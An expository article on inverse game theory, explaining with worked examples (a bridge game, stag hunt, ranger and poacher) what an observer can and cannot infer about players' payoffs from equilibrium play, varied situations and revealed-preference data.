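# Can an Observer Learn a Game's Payoffs from the Players' Actions?

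## Games, payoffs and what an observer could hope to learn

Game theorists normally start from what players want and work out what they will do. In inverse game theory, an observer watches the players round after round and tries to infer their payoffs, the numbers they attach to outcomes, from their actions alone. The players might be bidders in an auction, drivers choosing routes across a city, or poachers deciding where to hunt while rangers decide where to patrol. Economists have studied a one-person version of this problem, called revealed preference, since Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. The problem is harder with several players, because what each one does depends on what it expects the others to do.

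How much the observer can learn depends on the data. Actions from a single unchanging situation usually leave a great many payoffs possible. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that any equilibrium is compatible with a game in which every outcome is worth zero to everybody. Data from varied situations rule out many of the possible payoffs. An observer who can intervene may learn still more. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a principal, an observer who can pay the players or send them signals but takes no action in the game. They prove that the principal can learn everything about the payoffs that matters for behaviour, to any desired precision, provided the players learn from experience in a fairly weak sense. Aspects of the payoffs that don't affect behaviour cannot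 be recovered from it.

### The basic definitions

A normal-form game consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. For example, two drivers, Row and Column, reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each can yield or go. The payoffs come from a version of "chicken" in Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). Row's payoff is listed first in each cell.

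| | Column yields | Column goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, such as yielding two times in three. Players who face uncertainty compare actions by their expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

A best response is an action that gives a player its highest expected payoff against what it expects the others to do. If Column yields with probability *q*, Row earns 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) on average by yielding and 7*q* by going. Row's best response is to go when *q* is above 2/3 and to yield when *q* is below 2/3. At exactly 2/3, Row is indifferent.

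In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The bridge game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other yields. In the third, both drivers yield with probability 2/3, which makes each indifferent between going and yielding, and each earns 4⅔ on average.

Aumann found it puzzling that players should end up in a Nash equilibrium, since each would need some reason to expect the others to play their parts. Correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition. Some device, such as a traffic light, picks a combination of actions at random and privately suggests to each player its own part. The rule for making suggestions is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Suppose the device at the bridge picks "both yield", "only Row goes" and "only Column goes" with probability 1/3 each. When the device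 suggests that Row yield, Column is equally likely to have been told to yield or to go, so obeying earns Row (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. When it suggests that Row go, Row knows that Column will yield, so going earns 7 and yielding earns 6. Each driver averages 5, and no mixture of the three Nash equilibria gives both of them that much. Aumann also proved that no device is necessary. If players start from the same prior beliefs, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given its own information, the resulting distribution of play is a correlated equilibrium.

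All these notions describe players who already know what to expect. Regret is a way to judge players who are still finding out. It measures how much more a player would have earned with the best single fixed action, given what the others did. Let *u*<sub>i</sub> be player *i*'s payoff, *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup> its action in round *t*, and *a*<sub>−i</sub><sup>t</sup> the actions of everyone else in that round. After *T* rounds the regret is

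$$R_i(T)=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a,a_{-i}^{t})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a_i^{t},a_{-i}^{t}).$$

Suppose that over four rounds Column yields, yields, goes and yields, while Row yields, goes, goes and yields. Row earns 6 + 7 + 0 + 6 = 19. Row would have earned 21 by going every time and 20 by yielding every time, so Row's regret is 21 − 19 = 2, or half a unit per round. This comparison holds Column's actions fixed, so it ignores how Column might have reacted if Row had always gone.

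A no-regret player is one whose average regret per round goes to zero whatever the others do. This is a weak requirement for rationality, and simple rules meet it. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews several, including exponential weights, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done well in the past. With *k* actions and payoffs between 0 and *h*, its expected regret per round after *n* rounds is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*). For a driver at the bridge, this bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds. A player can use such a rule without knowing its own payoffs in advance.

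This kind of learning leads to correlated equilibrium if it meets a stricter test. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, describe swap regret, which measures what a player would have gained by replacing one action with another wherever it occurred, as in "every time you yielded, you should have gone". If every player's average swap regret approaches zero, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, show that the same happens when players switch actions with probabilities proportional to their regret for not having used the alternatives. Vanishing ordinary regret guarantees only a looser condition, coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing the action suggested to them.

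### What behaviour cannot reveal

If we subtract 6 from Row's payoffs at the bridge whenever Column yields and add 3 whenever Column goes, Row gets 0 instead of 6 when both yield, 5 instead of 2 when only Column goes, 1 instead of 7 when only Row goes, and 3 instead of 0 in a collision. In the original game Row was always better off if Column yielded. In the new one Row is always better off if Column goes, even if they collide. Row behaves identically in both games, because going still beats yielding by 1 when Column yields and falls short by 2 when Column goes, so Row still switches at *q* = 2/3.

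The same holds in any game. Add to player *i*'s payoff any amount *W*(*a*<sub>−i</sub>) that depends only on the others' actions, and for every pair of its own actions *a* and *a*′,

$$[u_i(a,a_{-i})+W(a_{-i})]-[u_i(a',a_{-i})+W(a_{-i})]=u_i(a,a_{-i})-u_i(a',a_{-i}).$$

*W* cancels, so best responses and both kinds of equilibrium don't change. It also cancels in the regret formula, because it adds the same total to both sums. In the four rounds above, Row's regret is 2 under either set of payoffs. This argument assumes that Row takes Column's actions as given. A driver who could influence Column's actions, now or in later rounds, would care which action Column took, so *W* could affect behaviour.

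The part of the payoffs that cancels may still be important. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call it the game's nonstrategic component and show that it does not affect the equilibria but changes how good they are for the players. If both drivers at the bridge have the altered payoffs, mutual yielding changes from the outcome with the highest total payoff to the one with the lowest. An observer can ignore this difference when predicting traffic, but not when judging whether the drivers need a second lane.

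Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number also doesn't change its best responses. If we multiply Row's payoffs by 5, Row gains 5 from going when Column yields and loses 10 from going when Column goes, and the two still balance at *q* = 2/3. Squaring the payoffs keeps the outcomes in the same order but moves the balance point, as the table shows.

| Row's payoffs | Gain from going if Column yields | Gain from going if Column goes | Row goes when *q* is above | Payment that makes Row willing to yield to a yielding Column |
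|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shifted by *W* | 1 | −2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Multiplied by 5 | 5 | −10 | 2/3 | 5 |
| Squared | 13 | −4 | 4/17 | 13 |

Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, studied transformations that convert each player's payoffs outcome by outcome. The paper proved that shifts and positive rescalings are the only such transformations that preserve best responses in every game, and also the only ones that preserve Nash equilibria in every game. Other transformations may preserve best responses or equilibria in a particular game.

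The last column of the table introduces payments. Suppose a principal offers to pay Row for yielding when Column is sure to yield. Row becomes willing at a payment of 1 with the original payoffs, and at 5 with payoffs five times as large. Two drivers who looked identical crossing the bridge now behave differently, because their payoffs can be measured against money, which has a fixed unit. The shifted payoffs give the same result as the originals, so payments reveal the scale of the payoffs but nothing more about *W*.

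This works because the principal can assume, as Zhang and colleagues do, that money simply adds to the player's payoff. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a review of identification in econometrics, gives an example with the same logic. If people are asked in a survey whether they would pay more than some number of dollars for a product, the price in the question fixes the scale of their valuations, so the analyst cannot choose it. The principal therefore learns each player's payoff in dollars separately, but cannot tell from the payments whether a dollar means as much to Row as to Column.

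Games are strategically equivalent if their payoffs differ only in ways that never change how a player compares its own actions. Zhang and colleagues use the term only for the shift by *W*, which an observer cannot determine even with payments. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026), where the observer can recommend actions but has no money to offer, also includes positive rescaling. At the bridge, an observer with money can hope to recover two differences between Row's four payoffs, 1 and −2, while an observer without money can hope to recover only the signs and ratio of those differences.

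### Four goals that are easy to confuse

An observer's most modest goal is to rationalise the data, which means finding some payoffs under which the assumed decision rule predicts the observed play. This is often so easy that the observer learns little. If every payoff is zero, for example, any play is an equilibrium, so finding that these payoffs fit the data reveals nothing about the players.

Identification is a much stronger requirement. It concerns what unlimited data of a given kind would determine, and in Lewbel's account it comes logically before any statistics. Two sets of payoffs are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. Often the data narrow the possibilities without reducing them to one. Lewbel gives the example of a household survey that records only the share of spending that goes on food. If the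 average is 30 per cent, the average share for clothing must lie between 0 and 70 per cent, and a bigger survey will not shrink that interval. In inverse game theory, the equivalent of this interval is the feasible payoff set, which contains all the payoffs for which the decision rule predicts the observed behaviour. Given the invariances, an observer can at best narrow this set to strategically equivalent games.

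Estimation means approximating the identified quantity from the data available. Suppose the drivers play the mixed equilibrium at the bridge, and the observer already knows that Row gains by going when Column yields. Row mixes only if indifferent, so Row's possible loss divided by Row's possible gain must equal *q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that Column yields. Column's behaviour therefore identifies this ratio, which is 2 when *q* = 2/3. But the observer has to estimate *q* by counting. If Column yields in two thirds of 100 rounds, an interval of two standard errors around that frequency runs from about 0.57 to 0.76, which gives a range of 1.3 to 3.2 for the ratio. After 10,000 rounds with the same frequency, the range is 1.9 to 2.1. More rounds would narrow it further, but no number of rounds would identify the scale of Row's payoffs, or *W*.

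The remaining goal is to predict what players will do under new conditions, and payoffs that fit past data may not predict this correctly. Suppose Column always yields and Row always goes. The observer can conclude that Row gains by going against a yielding Column, but has no evidence about what Row would lose in a collision. If the gain is 1, a loss of 2 and a loss of 1/2 both fit the data perfectly. If Column then starts yielding only half the time, a Row who stands to lose 2 will yield, since going would lose 1/2 on average, while a Row who stands to lose 1/2 will keep going, for an average gain of 1/4.

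Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader, who commits to a strategy first, and a follower, who responds to it with some noise. The leader wants to use what it learns about the follower to choose a better strategy. In one case they construct, observing a single fixed pair of strategies for any number of rounds cannot guarantee a nearly optimal choice with probability above one half. But the leader only needs payoffs that predict nearly the right responses to the strategies it might use, which can be a more modest goal than finding the follower's true payoffs. Bergerault and colleagues argue that this is the right goal when someone is going to act on the answer.

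### What the observer sees and what the observer assumes

Whether an observer can reach any of these goals depends partly on what they can see or change. In the most limited case, the observer sees only a sample of actions from a single equilibrium. Other observers may see the same players with different opponents, prices or rules, know how often the players choose each action rather than just which one they prefer, or have a full record of the players' learning from the first round. Active observers can also change the situation, by varying their own strategy if they are in the game, or by recommending actions or paying players to take them if they are outside it.

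What the observer can learn depends just as much on what they assume about how players decide. Lewbel remarks that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment, and the bridge example shows why. Suppose Column always yields and Row goes in 73 per cent of rounds. If Row always plays a best response, Row must be indifferent, so the gain from going is zero. If Row instead follows quantal response, Row's choices are noisy, and better actions are more likely but not certain. In the standard logit form, the odds of going are *e* raised to the power of the gain times a precision parameter. Odds of 73 to 27 then imply that gain times precision is about 1, so the gain is about 1 if the precision is 1, but about 5 if the precision is 0.2. This is another form of the problem of scale. And if Row is a no-regret player early in a long game, Row may have yielded in the other 27 per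 cent of rounds only because Row was still learning.

Noise can even help the observer. In the setting of Alanqary and colleagues, if players always choose their best action, some games that are not strategically equivalent produce identical responses to every possible recommendation. If players sometimes choose any action at least as good as the recommended one, recommendations identify the payoffs up to shifts and scale, for almost all games in which each action beats each alternative in some circumstances. The observer has the same power in both cases, and only its assumptions about the players differ. Under most such assumptions, players choose for the sake of the game itself. But a player who knows that someone is watching, and stands to lose from what the observer learns, has a reason to choose differently.

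## What a single observed equilibrium reveals

The simplest record an observer could have comes from players who have settled into an equilibrium and repeat it with the same opponents, rules and stakes. Much of inverse game theory started from this case. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) asked in general form which payoffs could have motivated the players' equilibrium behaviour. Computer scientists working on inverse reinforcement learning had already asked this about single decision-makers and found that many different goals fit the same behaviour, an ambiguity that is worse with several players.

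### The feasible payoff set

Take an observer who has watched for so long that they know the exact probability *p* of every combination of actions. If play is a correlated equilibrium, a player who receives the suggestion *a* cannot gain by playing *a*′ instead. So for every player *i* and every such pair of actions,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a,a_{-i})-u_i(a',a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

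A Nash equilibrium satisfies the same inequalities, except that *p* then comes from players who randomise independently.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers observe that a Nash equilibrium is easy to rationalise, though hard to compute. Game theorists usually know *u* and look for *p*. Finding a Nash equilibrium then involves multiplying unknown probabilities by each other, and the problem is intractable even with two players. The observer knows *p* and looks for *u*, so each unknown payoff is multiplied only by a known number. The inequalities are therefore linear, and standard linear programming can solve them.

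The feasible payoff set consists of every *u* that satisfies all the inequalities on the list. Multiplying feasible payoffs by any positive number keeps them feasible, so the set is a cone with its tip at the all-zero game. That game is feasible whatever *p* is, because every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. An observer could exclude it, but Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that any constant game also fits any behaviour. So does any game in which each player's payoff depends only on what the others do.

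Even without these trivial games, the set can contain games that differ in important ways. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two hunters who each choose between stag and hare. The observer only ever sees both hunt stag. Neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone, which gives two inequalities. These involve four of the eight payoffs and leave the other four free. Games A and B in the table satisfy both inequalities.

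| | Original game | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hunt stag** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Only hunter 1 hunts stag** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **Only hunter 2 hunts stag** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| **Both hunt hare** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| **Equilibria without randomising** | Both stag, or both hare | Both stag | Anything except both hare |

If one hunter switched permanently to hare, the other would also switch in the original game but would keep hunting stag in games A and B. An observer who picked either of those games would explain the past actions perfectly but mispredict the other hunter's response.

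### What indifference reveals

Mixed equilibria are more informative. A player randomises between two actions only if both earn the same, and this turns an inequality into an equation. Suppose a ranger patrols either the north or the south of a park, a poacher hunts in one or the other, and both randomise. The ranger goes north with probability 0.25. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> be what the poacher gains by hunting in the north rather than the south when the ranger is in the north, and let *d*<sub>2</sub> be the same gain when the ranger is in the south. Since the poacher is indifferent,

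$$0.25\,d_1+0.75\,d_2=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_1=-3\,d_2.$$

The observer has learned only the ratio of *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>2</sub>. The poacher prefers to be wherever the ranger is not if *d*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and *d*<sub>1</sub> = −3, but wherever the ranger is, as a secret informer might, if *d*<sub>2</sub> = −1 and *d*<sub>1</sub> = 3. If both are zero, the poacher doesn't care. All of these values, and any multiple of them, fit the record equally well. To rule out the informer, the observer has to rely on general knowledge about poachers.

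Each player's frequencies reveal something about the other player's payoffs. Suppose a new law doubles the poacher's loss from hunting near the ranger, so that *d*<sub>1</sub> goes from −3 to −6 while *d*<sub>2</sub> stays at 1. In the new equilibrium, the ranger goes north only one night in seven, because that is now enough to keep the poacher indifferent. The poacher's own frequencies stay the same, since they depend on the ranger's payoffs, which the law did not change, so an observer who recorded only the poacher's movements would see no effect.

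In larger games, indifference determines a smaller share of the payoff gaps that affect behaviour. If each player has *n* actions, a player's behaviour depends on *n*(*n* − 1) independent payoff gaps between its own actions, but indifference between all *n* actions supplies only *n* − 1 equations. With two actions there is one equation for two gaps, and with ten actions there are nine equations for 90. Freihaut and Ramponi attribute the shortage of equations to the fact that payoffs depend on combinations of players' actions, while a strategy gives probabilities only for one player's own actions.

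An assumption about the game can help more than extra data. Suppose the observer knows the game is zero-sum, so whatever the poacher gains, the ranger loses. Both players' indifference conditions then apply to the same four payoffs and determine them except for an added constant, the scale and the sign. The assumption helps this much only because the game is small. If each player had ten actions, there would be 100 unknown payoffs and only 18 equations.

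### How earlier work settled on one answer

Kuleshov and Schrijvers assume that a small number of quantities determine all the payoffs through a formula the observer knows. In a traffic game, for example, a driver's payoff is minus the total delay on the roads they take, and each road's delay depends only on how many drivers use it. Twenty drivers with three routes each can produce about 3.5 billion combinations of actions, but a network of ten roads has at most 200 different delays. The observer can rewrite the inequalities in terms of these delays and solve for them.

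This is efficient only if a computer can work out the inequalities without listing every combination of actions. In the traffic game, it needs probabilities such as the chance that exactly seven other drivers use a certain road, and it can calculate these by adding one driver at a time. Kuleshov and Schrijvers find similar methods for most families of compactly described games in the literature, including scheduling games and games in which players affect only their neighbours in a network. In all of these, the time needed to rationalise an equilibrium grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description.

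If the observer doesn't know the structure, such as which players are neighbours, then finding the payoffs and the structure together is NP-hard, however. A fast general method for this problem would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where each clause offers three ways to satisfy it. Kuleshov and Schrijvers turn each variable into a player and each clause into a game with three candidate networks, so choosing a network means choosing how to satisfy the clause. Players keep the same payoffs in every game, so a variable can't be true in one clause and false in another. The result requires that players care about their own choice in at least some circumstances. Otherwise a game in which every payoff is zero would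 fit every structure, and the problem would be trivial.

Even an observer who knows the game's structure can only narrow the payoffs to a set of possibilities. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's parameters to sum to 1, which excludes the all-zero game and fixes the scale, and then select the solution that minimises a function the observer chooses. In network games, constant payoffs still meet this requirement. They suggest avoiding constant payoffs by choosing the non-negative parameters with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread ones. But the most evenly spread numbers that sum to 1 are all equal, so this rule would select the constant payoffs it is meant to avoid.

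Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, also use maximum entropy, but to select a prediction of behaviour rather than a game. They assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known features, such as a driver's travel time, distance, fuel use and time spent stopped. The observer doesn't know the weights, so they require the predicted behaviour to have no more swap regret than the observed behaviour under every possible set of weights. Many predictions usually meet this requirement, and the method picks the most evenly spread one. They prove that this choice minimises the worst-case prediction error among the predictions that qualify. The calculation also produces an estimate of the weights, but the guarantee covers only the predictions, so the estimated weights may not be the true ones.

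The researchers tested the method on a simulated rush hour with seven drivers and four routes, which allows 16,384 combinations. It came close to its best accuracy after only 16 observations. Counting how often each combination occurred eventually gave better predictions, but only after about 10,000 observations. The estimated weights also helped predict behaviour under new conditions. When the researchers added a highway, the prediction error was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a standard logistic model, about 6.8 for guessing uniformly and about 2.7 for the true distribution. The test favoured the method because the simulated drivers cared about exactly the features it used. An observer who left out something real drivers care about, such as safety, could not count on similar accuracy.

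A later paper also called *Inverse Game Theory* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead selects the payoffs furthest from the edges of the cone, because small changes in the data are least likely to rule them out. This works only if the cone has an interior, so it fails for the poacher, whose possible gaps form a line with no interior. Other recent work, including *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) and *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), assumes quantal response instead of Nash equilibrium, which makes the players' exact frequencies more informative.

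Each of these approaches adds something that the record of play doesn't contain. Some add claims about the world, such as how the road network is laid out or what drivers care about, which the observer might be able to check. A preference for evenly spread or centrally placed solutions is only a rule for breaking ties. Two observers who apply different rules to the same data can report different payoffs, and nothing in the data will show which of them is right.

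### Estimating the whole set from a sample

Barbara and colleagues estimate the entire feasible payoff set instead of choosing a single game from it. Anyone who later needs a single game can select one using whatever rule or extra knowledge suits the purpose. In their setting, two players each have *n* actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, and they play a fixed equilibrium. The observer knows neither the game nor the equilibrium, and sees only independent samples of the players' actions.

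The error is the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one. Each game in either set has a nearest game in the other set, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of these nearest distances. The distance between two games is the largest difference in any single payoff. An estimate therefore has a large error if it leaves out feasible games or includes everything. The observer wants an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. To estimate the set, the observer counts how often each player uses each action and returns all the payoffs for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium.

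Rare actions make this impossible to guarantee for exact equilibria. Suppose the ranger always patrols the north and the poacher always hunts in the south. The observer can conclude that, with the ranger in the north, the south is at least as good for the poacher as the north. If the poacher instead hunts in the north one night in 10,000, the two must be exactly equally good, because nobody in an exact equilibrium plays an inferior action, even rarely. Payoffs of 1 in the south and −1 in the north are feasible for the poacher who never goes north, but they are at a distance of at least 1 from every pair of payoffs that is feasible for the poacher who occasionally does.

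After 1,000 nights, there is still a 90 per cent chance that the occasional visitor has not yet gone north, and until that happens the two poachers look identical. If π is the probability of the rare action, Barbara and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds has to be at least

$$\frac{\log\big(1/(4\delta)\big)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi)\big)}.$$

With δ at 5 per cent, this is about 160 rounds if π is one in 100, and about 16,000 if it is one in 10,000. Since π can be arbitrarily small, no number of rounds is enough for every equilibrium. The difficulty comes from assuming that the players follow the equilibrium exactly, which forces the observer to treat a single careless trip north as proof that the poacher is indifferent.

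One solution is to assume that players use every action either never or with at least some minimum probability π<sub>min</sub>. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed is then proportional to

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{2}},$$

and the counting method achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so no other method can do much better. The first term is the cost of finding out which actions the players use at all. The second is the cost of estimating how often they use them, and it means that halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

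The proof that counting is good enough links each player's payoffs to the other player's frequencies, as in the example of the ranger and the poacher. Suppose the observer has correctly identified which actions the players use, but has their frequencies slightly wrong. Take any payoffs for player 1 that are feasible under the true frequencies. Under the estimated frequencies, the actions player 1 uses may no longer earn exactly the same. Barbara and colleagues repair this by lowering the payoffs of the actions that now earn too much, lowering those of unused actions enough to keep them unattractive, and shrinking all the payoffs slightly to keep them between −1 and 1. No payoff changes by more than four times the total error in player 2's estimated frequencies, so the accuracy of what the observer learns about player 1 depends on how well they have measured player 2.

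The other solution is to allow players to be slightly wrong. In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than α by switching. If the poacher goes north with probability π, and north is worse than south by *h*, these trips lower the poacher's average payoff by π*h*. This loss must be at most α, so *h* can be as large as α/π. With α = 0.2 and π = 0.05, the limit is 4. Payoffs between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, so an observer can no longer infer from the rare trips that north is as good as south. The feasible set is almost the same as if the poacher never went north, so the sudden jump disappears.

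A small tolerance is still expensive. Barbara and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of rounds is at least proportional to

$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{2}\alpha},$$

and that counting achieves this rate when ε is small, roughly below 1/√*n*. Halving the tolerance therefore doubles the number of rounds. The hard cases are actions with a probability near α/2. With α = 0.1, a poacher who goes north on 5 per cent of nights could find it worse by any amount up to the maximum of 2. If the true figure is 6.5 per cent, the north can be worse by at most about 1.54. The observer has to distinguish between two very similar frequencies to get the set right. A cruder analysis would suggest that the cost grows with 1/α². Barbara and colleagues get the better rate by using the fact that players in an approximate equilibrium can only rarely take actions that cost them a lot, and the frequencies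 of rare actions vary less from sample to sample.

The tolerance is also useful when the players are in an exact equilibrium. The observer can estimate the set of all payoffs that would make their play an approximate equilibrium, which always includes the true payoffs. This requires no minimum probability, but the set is larger than the exact one, so the observer gains confidence in the estimate at the expense of precision.

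All these results concern how quickly an estimate approaches the feasible set, but observing more rounds of the same equilibrium doesn't shrink the set itself. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016), which studies play in slightly varied versions of a game, measures how much an observer has learned by the set's diameter, the largest distance between any two feasible games. With a single equilibrium and payoffs between −1 and 1, one feasible game gives every outcome a payoff of 1 and another gives every outcome −1. No two games in this range are further apart, so the diameter is as large after infinitely many rounds as it was before the first.

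Those two games are strategically equivalent, so confusing them might not matter to the observer. But the observer can also confuse games that are not equivalent. Watching the park for more nights would narrow the estimated ratio between the poacher's two gaps, but the observer still could not tell whether the poacher was avoiding or seeking the ranger.

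## What is gained when the choice situation varies

A single change in the park could show whether the poacher is avoiding the ranger or seeking the ranger out. If everyone knows that the ranger will spend the whole week in the north, a poacher who fears arrest will go south, while one who is secretly an informer will go north. The observer makes the same assumptions about how the poacher decides, and learns more only because the poacher faces a different choice. Economists first worked out how much such changes reveal in the case of a single buyer facing changing prices.

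### A buyer facing different prices

Samuelson started from the inference that a buyer who takes one bundle of goods when another was affordable must like the chosen bundle at least as much. Two purchases can then contradict each other. Suppose that at prices (1, 2) a buyer takes the bundle (1, 2.5), which is 1 unit of the first good and 2.5 of the second, and that at prices (2, 1) the buyer takes (2.5, 1). Each purchase costs 6. The other bundle would have cost 4.5 each time, so the buyer could have had it and spent the remaining 1.5 on more of both goods. The purchase at prices (1, 2) therefore shows that the buyer prefers (1, 2.5) to (2.5, 1), and the purchase at prices (2, 1) shows the reverse. No payoff function that rises with the quantity of each good fits both purchases.

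Contradictions can also run through longer chains. If the buyer takes the bundle *x*<sup>t</sup> at prices *p*<sup>t</sup>, this reveals *x*<sup>t</sup> to be at least as good as every bundle that would have cost no more at those prices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference says that whenever a chain of such comparisons leads from *x*<sup>t</sup> to *x*<sup>s</sup>,

$$p^{s}\cdot x^{t}\ \ge\ p^{s}\cdot x^{s}.$$

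In words, *x*<sup>t</sup> must not have been strictly cheaper when the buyer took *x*<sup>s</sup>. In the example, the left side is 4.5 and the right side is 6. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, credit Hal Varian with showing in 1982 that a finite record of purchases is consistent with payoff maximisation exactly when it satisfies this condition. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if any increasing payoff function fits the record, so does one that is also concave and piecewise linear. Concavity means that a buyer gains less from extra units the more they already have. So no finite record of purchases at fixed unit prices can show that a buyer's payoffs lack this property.

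Many payoff functions can fit choices that pass the test. Suppose another buyer takes (4, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs 6 and the other bundle would have cost 9, so the two choices do not contradict each other. If *x* and *y* are the two quantities, the payoff function √*x* + √*y* fits both purchases. So does the smaller of *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y*, although it makes the buyer indifferent between the chosen bundle and some others. If prices change to (1, 3) and the buyer has 12 to spend, the first function predicts (9, 1) and the second predicts (12, 0).

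Even unlimited data on purchases would not determine the payoffs up to shifts and scale. A buyer who faces no uncertainty only has to rank bundles, and squaring √*x* + √*y* leaves that ranking unchanged, so the buyer makes the same purchases. Squaring changed Row's behaviour at the bridge because Row was comparing average payoffs.

### When past purchases predict new ones

In 2006 Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra asked when an observer can predict purchases at new prices. In their model, prices and budgets are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the observer has to predict the buyer's purchases on further draws. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) summarises Beigman and Vohra's negative result. If the observer assumes only that payoffs increase with quantity, no method can guarantee useful predictions for every distribution, however many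 purchases the observer sees. This is because there are arbitrarily large sets of price situations where the buyer's demand in each could be high or low independently of the others, so purchases in some reveal nothing about the rest. Assuming concavity as well doesn't help, as Afriat's theorem suggests.

An observer can learn to predict purchases if demand cannot jump. Gauthier and colleagues state this result for buyers whose purchases change by at most a known multiple of any change in income. The observer can then find a demand function whose mean squared error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of observed purchases needed grows only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. The guarantee covers only prices drawn from the same distribution as those already observed, so a shop that has varied its prices by at most 10 per cent cannot use it to predict sales at double the price.

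With stronger assumptions about payoffs, an observer needs fewer purchases to predict what a buyer will do. Zadimoghaddam and Roth study buyers who can get at most one unit of each good and whose payoff is a weighted sum of the quantities. Such a buyer takes goods in order of value per unit of money. If the buyer takes more of good 1 than of good 2 when they cost 3 and 2, good 1 must be worth at least 1.5 times as much as good 2. If the buyer takes more of good 2 when the prices are 5 and 2, good 1 is worth at most 2.5 times as much. An observer who predicts by keeping such bounds for every pair of goods needs a number of purchases roughly proportional to the square of the number of goods.

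*Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reduced the number of purchases needed to roughly *d*/ε, for *d* goods and an error rate of ε, and proved that no method can manage with far fewer. Its method also tolerates a buyer who departs from the assumed payoffs on a small fraction of occasions, though the error grows correspondingly. For a buyer who always uses goods in fixed proportions, such as coffee and milk, the number of purchases needed doesn't grow with the number of goods, because each purchase reveals all the proportions.

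### Games with some actions removed

In a game, the observer can see what the players do when some of their actions become unavailable. *On the testable implications of collective choice theories* (Sprumont, 2000) considers an observer who sees what the players jointly choose from every combination of restricted menus. The choices fit Nash equilibrium if there are preferences over joint actions for which the choices in each restricted game are exactly its equilibria.

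This has testable consequences. Suppose the two hunters can also hunt boar. If both hunting stag is an equilibrium when stag, hare and boar are all available, it must still be one after the boar disappear, because losing an option gives nobody a new reason to switch. And if it is an equilibrium both when the hunters choose between stag and hare and when they choose between stag and boar, it must be one when they have all three options. If the observer sees all the equilibria in every game formed by removing options, consistency conditions of this kind are also enough to guarantee that some preferences fit the observations. With an incomplete record, deciding whether any preferences fit is an NP-complete problem, whereas checking a single buyer's purchases is easy.

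Behaviour that passes the test may also reveal little about whether the players are cooperating. Sprumont proves that when two players make a single definite choice from each menu, any behaviour that fits Nash equilibrium also fits cooperation, in the sense that neither player could do better without the other doing worse, though the two explanations may involve different preferences. Some cooperative behaviour doesn't fit Nash equilibrium, so the observer can sometimes rule out Nash play alone, but can never rule out cooperation without also ruling out Nash play.

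Sequential games can reveal preferences more directly. Ray and Zhou (2001), in *Game theory via revealed preferences*, study games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. The observer deletes branches from the game tree and sees the outcome of each reduced game. Ray and Zhou give necessary and sufficient conditions for these outcomes to be consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players' strategies are best responses from every point in the tree onwards, which rules out empty threats.

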